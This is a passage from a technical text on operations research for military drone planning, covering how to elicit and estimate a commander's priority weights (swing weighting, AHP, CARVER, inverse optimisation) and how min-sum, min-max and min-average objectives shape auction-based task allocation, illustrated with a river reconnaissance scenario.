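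Parnell and Trainor, who taught at West Point, found that students said they understood swing weights but then went back to judging importance alone. They designed a grid with importance along the top and range of variation down the side. Each measure goes in a cell, and a measure high on both must outweigh all others. The grid also records the reason for each weight. The U.S. Army used it in its 2005 study of base closures, which had to evaluate about 100 installations with the same model. Three experienced analysts took several hours to define the levels of the grid. Most drone missions don't allow that much time, but a staff could do this work before an operation.

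### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the commander compares priorities two at a time. The commander picks a phrase to describe how much more important one is than the other, and the analyst converts it to a number from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal importance, 3 weak, 5 strong and 9 absolute. Suppose the commander rates the radar site 3 against the crossings and 5 against the villages, and the crossings 3 against the villages. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals, so the crossings rate 1/3 against the radar site.

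| | Radar site | Crossings | Villages | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar site | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Crossings | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Villages | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in each row and takes the cube root of the product. This gives 2.47, 1 and 0.41, which the analyst then divides by their sum. Saaty's method uses the principal eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the same weights when there are only three items.

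These answers don't quite agree with each other. If the radar site counts three times as much as the crossings, and the crossings three times as much as the villages, the site should count nine times as much as the villages, not five. The consistency ratio measures such disagreement. Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2009), in *Influence of aggregation and measurement scale on ranking a compromise alternative*, give the formulas:

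CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1) and CR = CI / RI.

Here n is the number of items and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. λ equals n when the answers agree perfectly. RI is the average CI of randomly filled matrices, 0.58 for three items. In the river scenario λ is about 3.04, so CI is 0.019 and CR is 0.033, well under the usual limit of 0.10.

A low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with each other. The commander could misread the question and still answer consistently. The ratio also depends on how the analyst turns words into numbers. In *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Holder (1990) objects that two steps of "weakly more important" should not combine into "absolutely more important", as they do on Saaty's scale, where 3 × 3 = 9. He recommends a scale on which each step multiplies the value by the same factor. If each step doubles the value, 3 becomes 4 and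 5 becomes 16. The river answers are then perfectly consistent, because 4 × 4 = 16, but the weights change to 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05 even though the commander's words are the same.

The scale can determine whether a compromise can be selected at all. Ishizaka and colleagues compared seven scales on a choice between two extreme candidates and a compromise. With two of the scales, the usual additive form of AHP never selected the compromise.

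Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found a similar problem in a NASA study. Astronauts compared 20 features of a planned space station in pairs, and NASA counted every "more important" as 2. When Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and changed each 2 to 6, a room table and trash removal swapped places in the ranking, although the astronauts' answers were the same. Mazurek and Calvo proved that this kind of reversal can't happen when the weights come from row products, as in the calculation above.

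The example is weaker evidence against the eigenvector method than it looks. When the analyst uses 2, the consistency ratio is 0.08, but the published weights imply a ratio of about 0.6 when the analyst uses 6, so an analyst following Saaty's rule would have rejected that second matrix. Still, the same answers can pass or fail the test depending on which number the analyst chooses.

### Rank reversal

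Belton and Gear raised the best-known objection to AHP in 1983. When the analyst uses pairwise comparisons to score the options as well as to weight the aims, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others.

**Example – A worse route reverses the order of two others**

A staff compares two drone routes on coverage and concealment, with equal weights. Route A has three times the coverage of route B but half the concealment. The scores on each criterion add up to 1, so A gets 0.75 for coverage and 0.33 for concealment, and B gets 0.25 and 0.67. A wins with a weighted average of 0.54 to B's 0.46.

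Someone then proposes route C, which has the same coverage as A and a quarter of its concealment. C is worse than A, but it takes a large share of the coverage score, where A was strong, and very little of the concealment score, where B was strong. The totals become 0.37 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.25 for C, so B now ranks first.

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls such rankings arbitrary. He attributes this to the assumption that an analyst can set the weights of the criteria without considering the options. Swing weighting avoids that assumption because the analyst states the range of each criterion before asking for weights.

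Saaty, in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, replies that reversal is sometimes right. A woman who prefers hat A to hat B may switch to B if the shop has a second copy of A, because nobody else will be wearing B. In his calculation, A leads by 0.6 to 0.4 before the copy appears, and B leads by 0.51 to 0.24 afterwards. But Saaty changed one of the inputs, making B six times rarer than A instead of equally rare. That change explains why a person might reverse a preference, but it doesn't justify a reversal when every comparison between A and B stays the same, as in the route example.

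Belton and Gear proposed dividing scores by the highest score on each criterion instead of by the sum, according to the review *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2018). This keeps route A ahead of route B. Saaty also accepts that ranks will hold if the analyst fixes the weights and compares each option with an ideal one.

The correction can fail if the best option on some criterion drops out. Holder reworked a choice of computer system for British Airways that had used the correction. DB2 had narrowly beaten TPF, but removing the third and worst candidate put TPF ahead by 0.68 to 0.62. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, avoid reversals by linking the normalisation to the weights.

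A drone team can avoid most of this by using pairwise comparisons only to weight the aims. The software then counts the crossings and villages in each plan, so adding a plan doesn't change the others' scores. The question to the commander should still include the ranges, for example "How much more is seeing the radar site worth than watching both crossings?"

### Ratings, decision matrices and CARVER

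Direct rating is faster. The commander gives each aim a number, say 10 for the radar site, 8 for the crossings and 6 for the villages, without considering any tradeoff. These numbers are good evidence of how the commander ranks the aims, and perhaps of which gaps between them are larger. They don't show that the crossings are worth four-fifths as much as the radar site, because the commander may not have treated 0 on the scale as "worth nothing".

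Military staffs often compare courses of action in a weighted decision matrix, with a row for each course and a weighted column for each criterion. They multiply each cell by its column's weight and add up each row. If the cells contain measured results over stated ranges and the weights are swing weights, the matrix is an additive value model. If the cells contain ranks, checking three villages instead of two can earn as much as checking three instead of none. Adding a course that ranks between two others also widens the gap between their scores, even though neither course has changed.

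CARVER, a target-scoring method that U.S. Army special operations forces have used, has no weights. The name stands for criticality, accessibility, recuperability (how long the enemy would need for repairs), vulnerability, effect and recognizability. The *Target Analysis Process* in FM 34-36, an older Army manual, rates each target from 1 to 10 on each of the six factors, adds the ratings and puts the highest totals first, within the commander's intent.

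The method makes staff consider the same factors for every target, and the totals can start a discussion. As task scores for an allocator, they have several faults:

- The steps are unequal. On recuperability, the lower steps cover a day or two and the upper ones cover weeks.
- High ratings can hide an impossible task. A target with 10 on four factors and 1 on both accessibility and vulnerability totals 42, ahead of one with 6 on everything, which totals 36.
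- The factors overlap. The manual itself describes effect as closely related to criticality, so the same consequence can count twice.
- The scale doesn't start at zero. Ten targets with the lowest possible ratings add up to 60, as much as one target with the highest.

The manual also claims that working down the list makes the most of limited resources. This holds only when the targets use similar resources. In the river scenario with the original scores, taking the top task first gave a total of 11 when 12 was possible.

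Civilian users have adapted CARVER for defence. Mathieu and Rao (2011), in *Identifying drinking water and water treatment systems vulnerabilities*, note that the scoring can use any scale. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration adds a seventh attribute. In an unweighted sum, this cuts the share of each of the other attributes from a sixth to a seventh, so the weights change without anyone having to approve it.

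### Errors people make when giving weights

When the value function is a straight line, halving an aim's range should halve its points. In experiments, people usually adjust the points by much less. Researchers measure this with an index on which 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges under two methods and found values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. If one of the two crossings went out of reach, a commander who made about a third of the required adjustment would lower the points for the crossings from 60 to 50 instead of 30. The remaining crossing would then be worth five villages instead of three.

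One possible defence is that people already have sensible ranges in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this in the 1970s for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. They asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, then varied the set of alternatives. The weights hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that the students were using plausible ranges of their own. But von Nitzsch and Weber later found that weights based on such intuitive ranges were no better than weights given for stated ranges.

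The method of asking also affects the weights. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared direct importance ratings, tradeoff questions and swing weights in two experiments. Direct ratings did not respond to changes in an attribute's range. The highest index value in the study was 0.78, which is still short of full adjustment. Swing-weighting answers therefore need to be checked even when the question is well worded.

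Splitting an aim into parts can distort its weight too. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives broken down in more detail received significantly higher weights under several methods. The effect was somewhat weaker for methods that derived weights from judgements of whole options.

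This result may not predict what one commander will do. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, showed that averages over large groups can show patterns that don't hold for the individuals. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, a later experiment, found that splitting an attribute could raise or lower its weight. It suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly how strong their preferences are.

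*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) presents a model for correcting the bias. The model assumes that people start from equal weights and adjust too little.

**Example – The length of the list changes the plan**

A commander whose true weights are 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16 starts from equal weights and adjusts only halfway toward the true ones. If the form has three lines, one for each aim, the commander enters 0.43, 0.32 and 0.25, and the software still picks the no-villages plan.

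If the form lists all six tasks separately, the equal starting point gives half the weight to the three villages. The halfway answers are then 0.35 for the radar site, 0.32 for the two crossings together and 0.33 for the villages, and with these weights the software switches to the no-crossings plan.

Much of this evidence comes from students and others with no stake in the outcome. Experienced commanders may do better on familiar missions, but the staff can't assume so without testing the commanders' answers.

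### Asking about two plans

Before the software uses the weights, the engineer should show the commander two concrete plans without their scores and ask which one to fly. In the river scenario, a good first pair is the no-villages plan, which scores 160, and the mixed plan, which scores 140. If the commander picks the mixed plan, changing the weights won't help, for the reason given earlier. The engineer should instead ask how much the first crossing and the first village are worth compared with the rest.

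The points of 100, 60 and 30 also imply that the radar site is worth more than the other five tasks together (100 points to 90), which the commander may not have noticed. To test this, the engineer can suppose that the site were so far away that examining it took both drones, with one relaying the signal. The choice would then be between a plan to examine only the site and a plan to do the other five tasks.

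If the commander chooses the five tasks, the radar site is worth less than 90. The engineer can then remove two villages from the second plan, which lowers its score to 70, and ask again. If the commander now prefers the site, its value lies between 70 and 90. That is precise enough for the two-drone mission, because the site stays in the plan at any value above 30 when crossings are worth 30 and villages 10.

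## Estimating weights from a planner's past choices

When there is no time to question the commander, the staff may still have a record of earlier missions. Inverse optimisation estimates weights from this record by looking for those that make the planner's chosen allocations the best available, or nearly so.

The idea came to operations research from the study of earthquakes. *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) describes how geologists estimate the time seismic waves take to cross each part of the ground. They record when the waves reach several stations and assume that the waves took the quickest path. It is much less safe to assume that a planner picked the highest-scoring plan.

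### The basic formulation

For each past decision i, the engineer needs two things: the allocation x̂ᵢ that the planner chose, and the set Xᵢ of all the allocations that were possible at the time. If the planner was maximising a weighted sum, the weights satisfy

Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x̂ᵢ) ≥ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x) for every x in Xᵢ.

In a long record, some choices usually contradict others, so no useful weights satisfy every inequality. The engineer then needs a loss, which measures how far each choice falls short of the best. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, a review of the field, compare several. One of the simplest is the score the planner gave up:

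ℓᵢ(w) = max { Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x) : x in Xᵢ } − Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x̂ᵢ).

This is 0 when the planner's choice was optimal under the weights w. With N decisions on record, the estimation problem is to

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

subject to Σₖ wₖ = 1 and wₖ ≥ 0 for every aim k.

The weights must add up to 1. Otherwise, the software could set them all to 0, so every plan would tie for best with a score of 0, and the loss would be 0 whatever the planner had chosen. The condition also fixes the scale of the weights, since doubling them all wouldn't change any decision.

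Another loss measures the distance from the chosen plan to the nearest optimal one. Chan and colleagues report a proof that, with enough data, this loss leads to the best-fitting weights. But the proof assumes a smoothly varying problem, which rules out problems where drones must do whole tasks. A tiny change in the weights can also make the loss jump.

With two drones and six tasks, the software can compare the planner's choice with every possible plan. For larger teams, Chan and colleagues describe a method that builds the list of comparisons gradually. The software solves the ordinary allocation problem with trial weights. If the resulting plan scores better than the planner's choice under those weights, the software adds it to the list, estimates the weights again and repeats.

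### What one choice shows in the river scenario

Suppose the record holds a single mission with two drones, on which the planner examined the radar site and watched both crossings. Let the site score r, each crossing c and each village v. The chosen plan scores r + 2c, so:

- against the no-radar plan, r + 2c ≥ 2c + 3v, so r ≥ 3v
- against the no-crossings plan, r + 2c ≥ r + 3v, so 2c ≥ 3v.

The comparison with the mixed plan requires only c ≥ v, which already follows. The radar site is therefore worth at least three villages, and so are the two crossings together.

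The choice doesn't show how the planner weighs the radar site against a crossing, because the planner had room for both. If each village has a weight of 1, the choice is consistent with a weight of 3 for the site and 100 for each crossing, but also with 100 for the site and 1.5 for each crossing. A choice is evidence about the relative weights of two tasks only if the planner had to give up one for the other. Even a hundred missions with all three drones would therefore provide no evidence about the weights.

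The missing information would come from a mission with one drone.

| Drones | Planner's choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Three | All six tasks | Nothing |
| Two | Radar site and both crossings | r ≥ 3v and 2c ≥ 3v |
| One | Radar site | r ≥ 2c and r ≥ 3v |
| One | Both crossings | 2c ≥ r and 2c ≥ 3v |

If the planner sends the last drone to the radar site, the site is worth at least two crossings. If the planner sends it to the crossings, the site could still be worth more than one of them. Finding out would require a mission in which the planner had one drone, had already checked the villages and could reach only one crossing. As long as the planner never gives up the radar site, the choices set no upper limit on its weight.

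Even one choice can show that a set of weights is bad. The staff's original scores of 5, 3 and 2 violate the first inequality, because 5 is less than 3 × 2. The scores of 100, 30 and 10 from swing weighting satisfy both inequalities.

### Choosing among the weights that fit

Many sets of weights usually fit the planner's past choices, so the engineer needs a rule for choosing one. Ahuja and Orlin start from a prior estimate and find the smallest change that makes the observed choice optimal. They prove that when the original problem is a linear program, which allows fractions of tasks, this is also a linear program. Requiring whole tasks makes the problem harder, but the river scenario is small enough to solve by hand.

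Starting from 5, 3 and 2, the smallest total change lowers each village's score from 2 to 1.67 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Minimizing the largest single change instead raises the site's score to 5.25 and lowers each village's to 1.75. Both adjustments only make the chosen plan tie with the no-radar plan, so the software might still leave out the site. Requiring the chosen plan to win by a small margin prevents this.

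Some methods instead pick the weights that give the planner's choice the largest lead over the other options. If the weights of one site, one crossing and one village must add up to 1, this rule gives a site 0.5, a crossing 0.5 and a village 0. The zero comes entirely from the rule, and the planner's choice is no evidence that villages are worthless.

**Example – A perfect fit with useless weights**

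The planner chooses the mixed plan, which includes the radar site, one crossing and one village. As an earlier section showed, no set of positive weights makes this plan the best. The software still reports a loss of 0 because it sets the radar site's weight to 1 and the others to 0. Every plan with the radar site then ties for best, including the planner's.

The engineer fixes each village's score at 1 instead and runs the estimate again. The lowest loss is now 0.5, or half a village, when each crossing scores 1.5. Because some loss remains, a weighted sum may be the wrong form, and the planner may have been trying to get some of everything.

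### Learning weights or copying decisions

Software can also learn to repeat a planner's decisions without estimating any weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a robot learning from an expert how to drive across a city. A robot that copies the expert's turns can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, while one that has learned why the expert chose those roads, perhaps for their higher speed limits, can choose its own. Learning the expert's reasons is called inverse reinforcement learning when the decisions form a sequence. As in the river scenario, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

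Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, chose to copy an expert's decisions, as they considered inverse reinforcement learning too slow for large scheduling problems. Their method compares each task the expert assigned with every task the expert could have assigned at that moment but didn't. A classifier learns from the differences in deadline, distance and other features to predict which of two tasks the expert would put first. The software then schedules the task that wins the most comparisons. A second classifier determines whether to assign a task or wait.

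They tested the method on a naval problem in which a ship uses decoys to lure away incoming missiles. The data came from a training game with five types of decoy and ten types of threat. Thirty-five people, ranging from those with general knowledge of the problem to professionals, played 311 games. Players gained 10,000 points for each missile neutralised, lost 5,000 for each hit on the ship and paid 25 to 1,000 for each decoy.

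In 16 threat scenarios, at least one player had stopped every missile. The researchers trained the software on one such game from each of 15 scenarios, tested it on the remaining scenario, and repeated this for all 16. The software averaged 87,540 points, against 74,728 for the human players, and beat the human average in 12 scenarios. Gombolay and colleagues report a p-value below 0.011, but a one-sided binomial test on 12 wins out of 16 gives 0.038, which is weaker evidence but still below their 0.05 threshold.

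The human baseline was also easy to beat, because it included games that went badly, while the software learned only from games in which the ship escaped unharmed. The result shows that software can learn good tactics from 15 examples, but not that it beats the experts it learned from.

The study doesn't estimate what the players thought a decoy or a hit was worth. Because the game's scoring rules are known, its records would make a good test of inverse optimisation. An engineer could estimate the weights from the players' choices and compare them with those in the scoring rules.

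A schedule learned by copying a planner's decisions can still help an optimiser, but someone has to write the objective function first. Gombolay and colleagues used the learned schedule as a starting point for branch and bound, and report finding solutions up to 9.5 times faster than with optimisation alone.

Other researchers have applied inverse methods to problems closer to drone planning. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) covers vehicle routing, *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) covers the aims of factory planners, and *Spatiotemporal Attention-Augmented Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Task Allocation* (2025) covers task allocation among several agents.

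Expressing a commander's priorities as weights has two advantages over copying past decisions. The staff can read the weights and object to them, and the allocator can reuse them when the number of drones or the flying times change. Copying works better when the planner's reasoning doesn't fit any simple formula. Both approaches need a list of the features that matter. According to Gombolay and colleagues, earlier research found that experts are good at naming these features but have more trouble explaining how they reason about them.

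### How the record can mislead

**Mistakes.** Suppose a planner with one drone faced the same choice ten times, and sent it to the radar site nine times and to the crossings once. Minimising the loss gives r = 2c, an exact tie between the two plans, despite the planner's apparent preference for the site. With a tie, all ten choices are optimal and the loss is 0. Weights that favour the site make the one choice of the crossings a mistake, so their loss is higher.

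A model that allows for mistakes avoids this problem. In one common version, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to e^(α × score), where α measures how reliably the planner picks the better plan. Nine choices against one give r − 2c = ln 9 / α, or about 2.2 / α, so the site scores higher. The engineer still needs a separate source for α, because a careful planner with a slight preference and a careless one with a strong preference can produce the same record. Gombolay and colleagues similarly criticize a method by Zheng and colleagues for assuming that the software can measure how trustworthy each demonstration is.

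A planner's habits bias the estimated weights, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out over many decisions. A planner who always sends the first drone to the radar site, because the training course taught it that way, makes the site look more valuable on every mission. Gombolay and colleagues tested their method on artificial schedules in which the "expert" chose wrongly 20% of the time. With 15 schedules, it still reached at least 90% accuracy, both in choosing tasks and in recognising when to wait. But the wrong choices were random, so the test provides little evidence of how the method handles habits. The bias is worse if the planner only approved plans drafted by older software, because the estimate then recovers that software's weights.

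Estimated weights can be wrong when the record omits something the planner knew. For example, a planner may have skipped some villages because a foot patrol had visited them that morning. If the record doesn't mention the patrol, the estimate gives the villages a low weight, and the software will neglect them on days when there is no patrol.

The set Xᵢ must contain only the plans that were possible. If a constraint is left out, Xᵢ can include plans the planner could not have chosen, and the software will treat them as plans the planner rejected.

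**Example – Closed airspace becomes a low weight**

On the day of the two-drone mission, the airspace over all three villages was closed, but nobody recorded the closure. The software therefore calculates that the radar site is worth at least three villages, and so are the two crossings. The drones did every task that was open to them, so the planner's choice gives no information about the weights, and the planner might value one village more than the radar site.

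Chan and colleagues also review methods that estimate constraints from decisions. If a planner never sends drones to a village, these methods can't determine whether the village is worthless to the mission or forbidden, because the planner's choices would be the same in both cases. To find out, the engineer needs the airspace orders for that day.

If the record mixes choices from several planners, and one favours crossings while another favours villages, a single set of weights may describe neither planner. Gombolay and colleagues mention an early autopilot project that learned a separate model for each pilot to cope with the variation between them. The staff should also check that the commander agrees with the planner, since the estimated weights reflect the priorities of whoever made the choices.

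### Checking the weights on held-out decisions

The engineer can set aside some of the planner's past decisions before estimating the weights, then test how well the weights predict those decisions. The engineer can compare the result with predictions from the staff's original scores and from a simple rule such as "repeat the usual plan". If the estimated weights predict no better than these, there is little reason to use them.

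The test should count only decisions in which the planner had to give something up. Suppose six of ten held-out missions used the full team and had time for every task. Any positive weights predict those six correctly, so weights that get the other four wrong still appear 60% accurate.

The pattern of wrong predictions helps to identify the cause:

- Random mistakes tend to be scattered across the record, and the planner's choice usually scores only a little less than the predicted one.
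- Missing information produces errors that cluster, for example on the days when a patrol was out.
- A forgotten constraint produces errors that start or stop on the date when the constraint changed.

A habit is harder to detect, because it appears in both parts of the record and makes the predictions look accurate. The engineer should hold out all the decisions of one planner, or all the missions of one kind, instead of a random selection. In a second study, on a simulated hospital maternity ward, Gombolay and colleagues trained the software on more than 3,013 decisions by seven nurses, then showed its recommendations to 15 others. They accepted 90% of the recommendations that the software rated highly.

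Even this test would miss a habit that all planners share. To find one, the staff can pick a past mission where the habit and the stated priorities lead to different plans, and ask the commander which plan the drones should have flown.

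## Choosing between total travel, latest finish and average wait

Weights determine which tasks the drones do. If the team has time for every task, the total score no longer distinguishes between plans, so the objective function has to compare routes instead. Researchers call this problem multi-robot routing, in which a team has to visit a set of targets that each need one vehicle.

Three objectives are common. In their formulas, Lᵢ is the length of drone i's path, aⱼ is the time a drone reaches target j, and m is the number of targets.

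- Min-sum minimises the total length of all the paths, Σᵢ Lᵢ.
- Min-max minimises the longest single path, maxᵢ Lᵢ.
- Min-average minimises the average time at which the drones reach the targets, (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ.

All three are costs, so they need a constraint that every target is visited. Without it, the lowest-cost plan leaves every drone on the ground.

*Tutorial on Auction-Based Robot Coordination at ICRA 2006* (Dias, Jones, Kalra and colleagues, 2006) matches min-sum to saving energy, min-max to finishing the whole job early (as in mine clearing), and min-average to prompt service (as in search and rescue). A commander might use min-sum for a routine patrol when fuel is short. Min-max suits an advance that can't start until the drones have checked the last lane through a minefield. Min-average suits a search for scattered casualties, each of whom gains from an earlier arrival.

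### How the three objectives disagree

**Example – Four targets between two drones**

Two drones wait on a straight road at positions 0 and 11, with targets at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each drone flies one unit per minute and doesn't have to return.

| Plan | Total travel | Longest path | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drone visits all four | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| First drone visits 2 and 4, second visits 8 and 6 | 9 | 5 | 3.5 |

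Min-sum selects the first plan, which leaves the second drone idle. Under min-max and min-average, the drones share the work, which adds one unit of travel and moves the last arrival from minute 8 to minute 5.

An idle drone can serve as a reserve, but min-sum leaves one idle only when that shortens total travel. A commander who needs a reserve should therefore state it as a constraint.

**Example – One target on the left, three on the right**

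A single drone starts at 0. One target lies at −3 and three lie together at +4.

| Order | Path length | Arrival times | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone target first | 10 | 3, 10, 10, 10 | 8.25 |
| Group first | 11 | 4, 4, 4, 11 | 5.75 |

With one drone, the total path length and the longest path length are equal, so min-sum and min-max both put the lone target first, while min-average puts it last.

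If the lone target is the radar site, min-average makes the commander's first priority wait 11 minutes. The engineer can correct this by multiplying each arrival time by the target's weight. With a weight of w for the site and 1 for each of the others, visiting the site first gives a weighted total of 3w + 30 and visiting it last gives 11w + 12, so the site comes first when w is more than 2.25. The staff's original scores make the site worth 2.5 villages but only 1.67 crossings, so it comes first if the other targets are villages but not if they are crossings.

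With all three drones available, the choice of objective makes no difference in the river scenario. Every plan that completes the six tasks uses 180 minutes in total, finishes at minute 60 and has an average completion time of 45 minutes. The choice matters when one drone fails and the radar site's score is 7, because the plan without the villages and the plan without the crossings are then tied. Both use 120 minutes in total and finish at minute 60, but the average completion time is 50 minutes without the villages and 45 without the crossings. Villages take less time, so software that breaks the tie by average completion time would drop the crossings, even though they rank above the villages in the order.

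Engineers should also check which average a program minimizes. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) uses MINAVG to mean the average cost of a route, which is the total cost divided by the number of robots. For a fixed team, it therefore selects the same plan as min-sum.

### Turning an objective into a bid

In an auction, no vehicle compares whole plans, so each objective needs its own bidding rule. Tovey, Lagoudakis and colleagues (2005), in *The Generation of Bidding Rules for Auction-Based Robot Coordination*, proposed the first systematic way to derive one. The auction allocates one target per round, and the lowest bid wins because the bids are costs. The general principle is to give each target to the drone that would raise the team's cost least:

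- For min-sum, a drone bids the increase in the length of its own path. The other paths stay the same, so they cancel out.
- For min-max, it bids the full length of its path with the new target included. The lowest such bid raises the team's longest path least, or not at all.
- For min-average, it bids the increase in the sum of the arrival times at its own targets.

None of these bids requires a drone to know which targets the others have won.

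In the four-target example, the first drone wins the target at 2 in the first round under each rule, with a bid of 2. Under the min-sum rule, it then bids 2 for the target at 4, because that target is two units further on, and beats the second drone's bid of 3 for the target at 8. It wins the remaining rounds in the same way and visits all four targets.

Under the min-max rule, the first drone bids 4 for the target at 4 because its earlier travel counts too, so the second drone wins the target at 8 with a bid of 3. The first drone then takes the target at 4, and the second takes the target at 6 with a bid of 5 against the first drone's 6. The min-average rule divides the targets the same way. In this small case, each auction finds the best plan for its objective.

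Exact bids take too long to compute when a drone has many targets, because the drone has to find the shortest path through all of them. A common shortcut, cheapest insertion, keeps the existing path and tries the new target at each position along it.

### What the bounds guarantee

*Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) gave the first theoretical guarantees for a range of bidding rules and team objectives. *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) restates the main result that, under the min-sum rule, total travel is at most twice the minimum, even with cheapest insertion. The proof shows that each winning bid is at most twice the length of the shortest link between allocated and unallocated targets, then compares the total length of these links with that of the shortest network connecting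 everything.

Total travel can reach at least 1.5 times the minimum. Suppose drones start at 0 and 2, with targets at 1 and 3. The best plan has each drone fly one unit, for a total of 2. But both drones bid 1 for the target at 1. If the second drone wins the tie, it can add the target at 3 for 2 more units, while the first drone would have to bid 3. The second drone therefore visits both targets and flies 3 units.

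Auctioning all the targets separately but at the same time offers no such protection. Koenig and colleagues describe a row of targets one unit apart, each with its own robot at distance x. With ten robots and x = 100, every robot wins the target in front of it and the team travels 1,000 units, although one robot could have visited all ten targets in 109 units.

For the other two objectives, Dias and colleagues report bounds that grow with the size of the problem, in proportion to the number of drones n for min-max and the number of targets m for min-average. Both can be derived from the factor of 2:

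- No path is longer than the total, and the minimum total is at most n times the best possible longest path. The min-sum rule therefore keeps the longest path within 2n times the best.
- No target waits longer than the total travel, and the minimum total is at most m times the best possible average arrival. The min-sum rule therefore keeps the average within 2m times the best.

For three drones and twelve targets, these factors are 6 and 24, too loose to plan with. *An Approximation Algorithm for Time Optimal Multi-Robot Routing* gives a method without auctions that guarantees a finish within 5 times the earliest possible, for any number of robots. This is a tighter bound than 2n for teams of three or more drones.

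The factor of 2 also depends on conditions that drone missions often break. Koenig and colleagues assume that travel costs are the same for every robot, the same in both directions, and never lower by a detour. In a mixed fleet, costs differ between drones, and a strong wind makes them differ by direction. Their problem also has no hard constraints, so the bound doesn't cover the river scenario, where each drone has only 60 minutes. CBBA's guarantee of half the best score can't replace the bound either. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes that guarantee as considerably weaker for min-sum.

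Even when a bound on the total holds, it guarantees very little about how long any one target waits. In the lone-target example, the two visiting orders have totals of 10 and 11 minutes, so both are within 10% of the minimum, but the lone target waits 3 minutes in one and 11 in the other. A commander who needs the radar site examined by a certain time has to set a separate deadline for it.

### What the experiments found

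Auctions usually do much better than their worst case. Dias and colleagues report results within 1.4 times the optimum in most of their experiments. One set used two simulated robots and ten targets that were not in clusters:

| Bidding rule | Total travel | Longest path | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-sum | 193.50 | 168.50 | 79.21 |
| Min-max | 219.15 | 125.84 | 61.39 |
| Min-average | 219.16 | 128.45 | 59.12 |
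| Best possible for each objective | 189.15 | 109.34 | 55.45 |

Each rule did best on the objective it was derived from, including when targets were clustered. The min-sum rule came within about 2% of the lowest total travel, but its longest path was 54% longer than the best possible because one robot did most of the travelling. Switching to the min-max rule added 13% to total travel and cut the longest path by 25%.

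The trade-off isn't always so favourable. In another of their simulations, the min-average rule reduced the average arrival time by only 7% compared with the min-sum rule, while increasing total travel by 48%. The trade-off depends on the layout of the targets, so an engineer should run all three rules on the actual map before asking the commander to choose.

### Mixtures and penalties for unequal work

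A commander who wants both low fuel use and an early finish can have a mixture:

minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ maxᵢ Lᵢ.

The number λ is the extra travel the commander would accept to finish one unit sooner. In the four-target example, the cost function is 8 + 8λ for the one-drone plan and 9 + 5λ for the shared plan, so the drones share the work when λ is more than 1/3.

Time spent working at the targets affects the total and the latest finish differently. *Subadditive Load Balancing* (2019), which treats min-max routing as load balancing, allows for a fixed processing time at each target. If each target takes five minutes, every plan's total rises by the same 20 minutes, so the min-sum choice stays the same. But the one-drone plan now finishes at minute 28 and the shared plan at minute 15. An engineer who leaves out the time on task will underestimate how much earlier the shared plan finishes.

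Even a small weight on total travel is useful, because min-max alone ignores the length of every path but the longest.

Priorities can also enter the bids. *The Application of Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation to Ambulance Dispatch* (Schneider et al., 2020) describes an auction in which a bid can combine travel distance with task priority, though the engineer has to normalise the two first. Schneider et al. also measure idle time, which is how long a robot waits for the others after its last task. Reporting idle time lets staff see an imbalance without adding another term to the objective.

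Some designers penalise unequal workload directly, as Shakeel and colleagues do in their disaster-response system. A simple penalty is λ times the difference between the longest and shortest paths.

**Example – A balance penalty that rewards wasted flying**

In the four-target example, the cost function now gives 8 + 8λ for the one-drone plan and 9 + λ for the shared plan. Any λ above 1/7 makes the drones share the work, so the engineer sets λ to 2 to be safe.

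The shared plan has paths of 4 and 5 and costs 11. If the planner allows detours, the first drone can fly one unnecessary unit, which makes both paths 5 units long and lowers the cost to 10. A penalty on the longest path alone would not reward the detour.

A design's stated aim may also be missing from its formula. *Flying by Inference* (Arshid, Krayani and colleagues, 2026) describes an allocation meant to balance the workload among drones and minimise total travel. Its objective function contains only total travel, and the penalties listed with it concern collisions, separation and unvisited targets.

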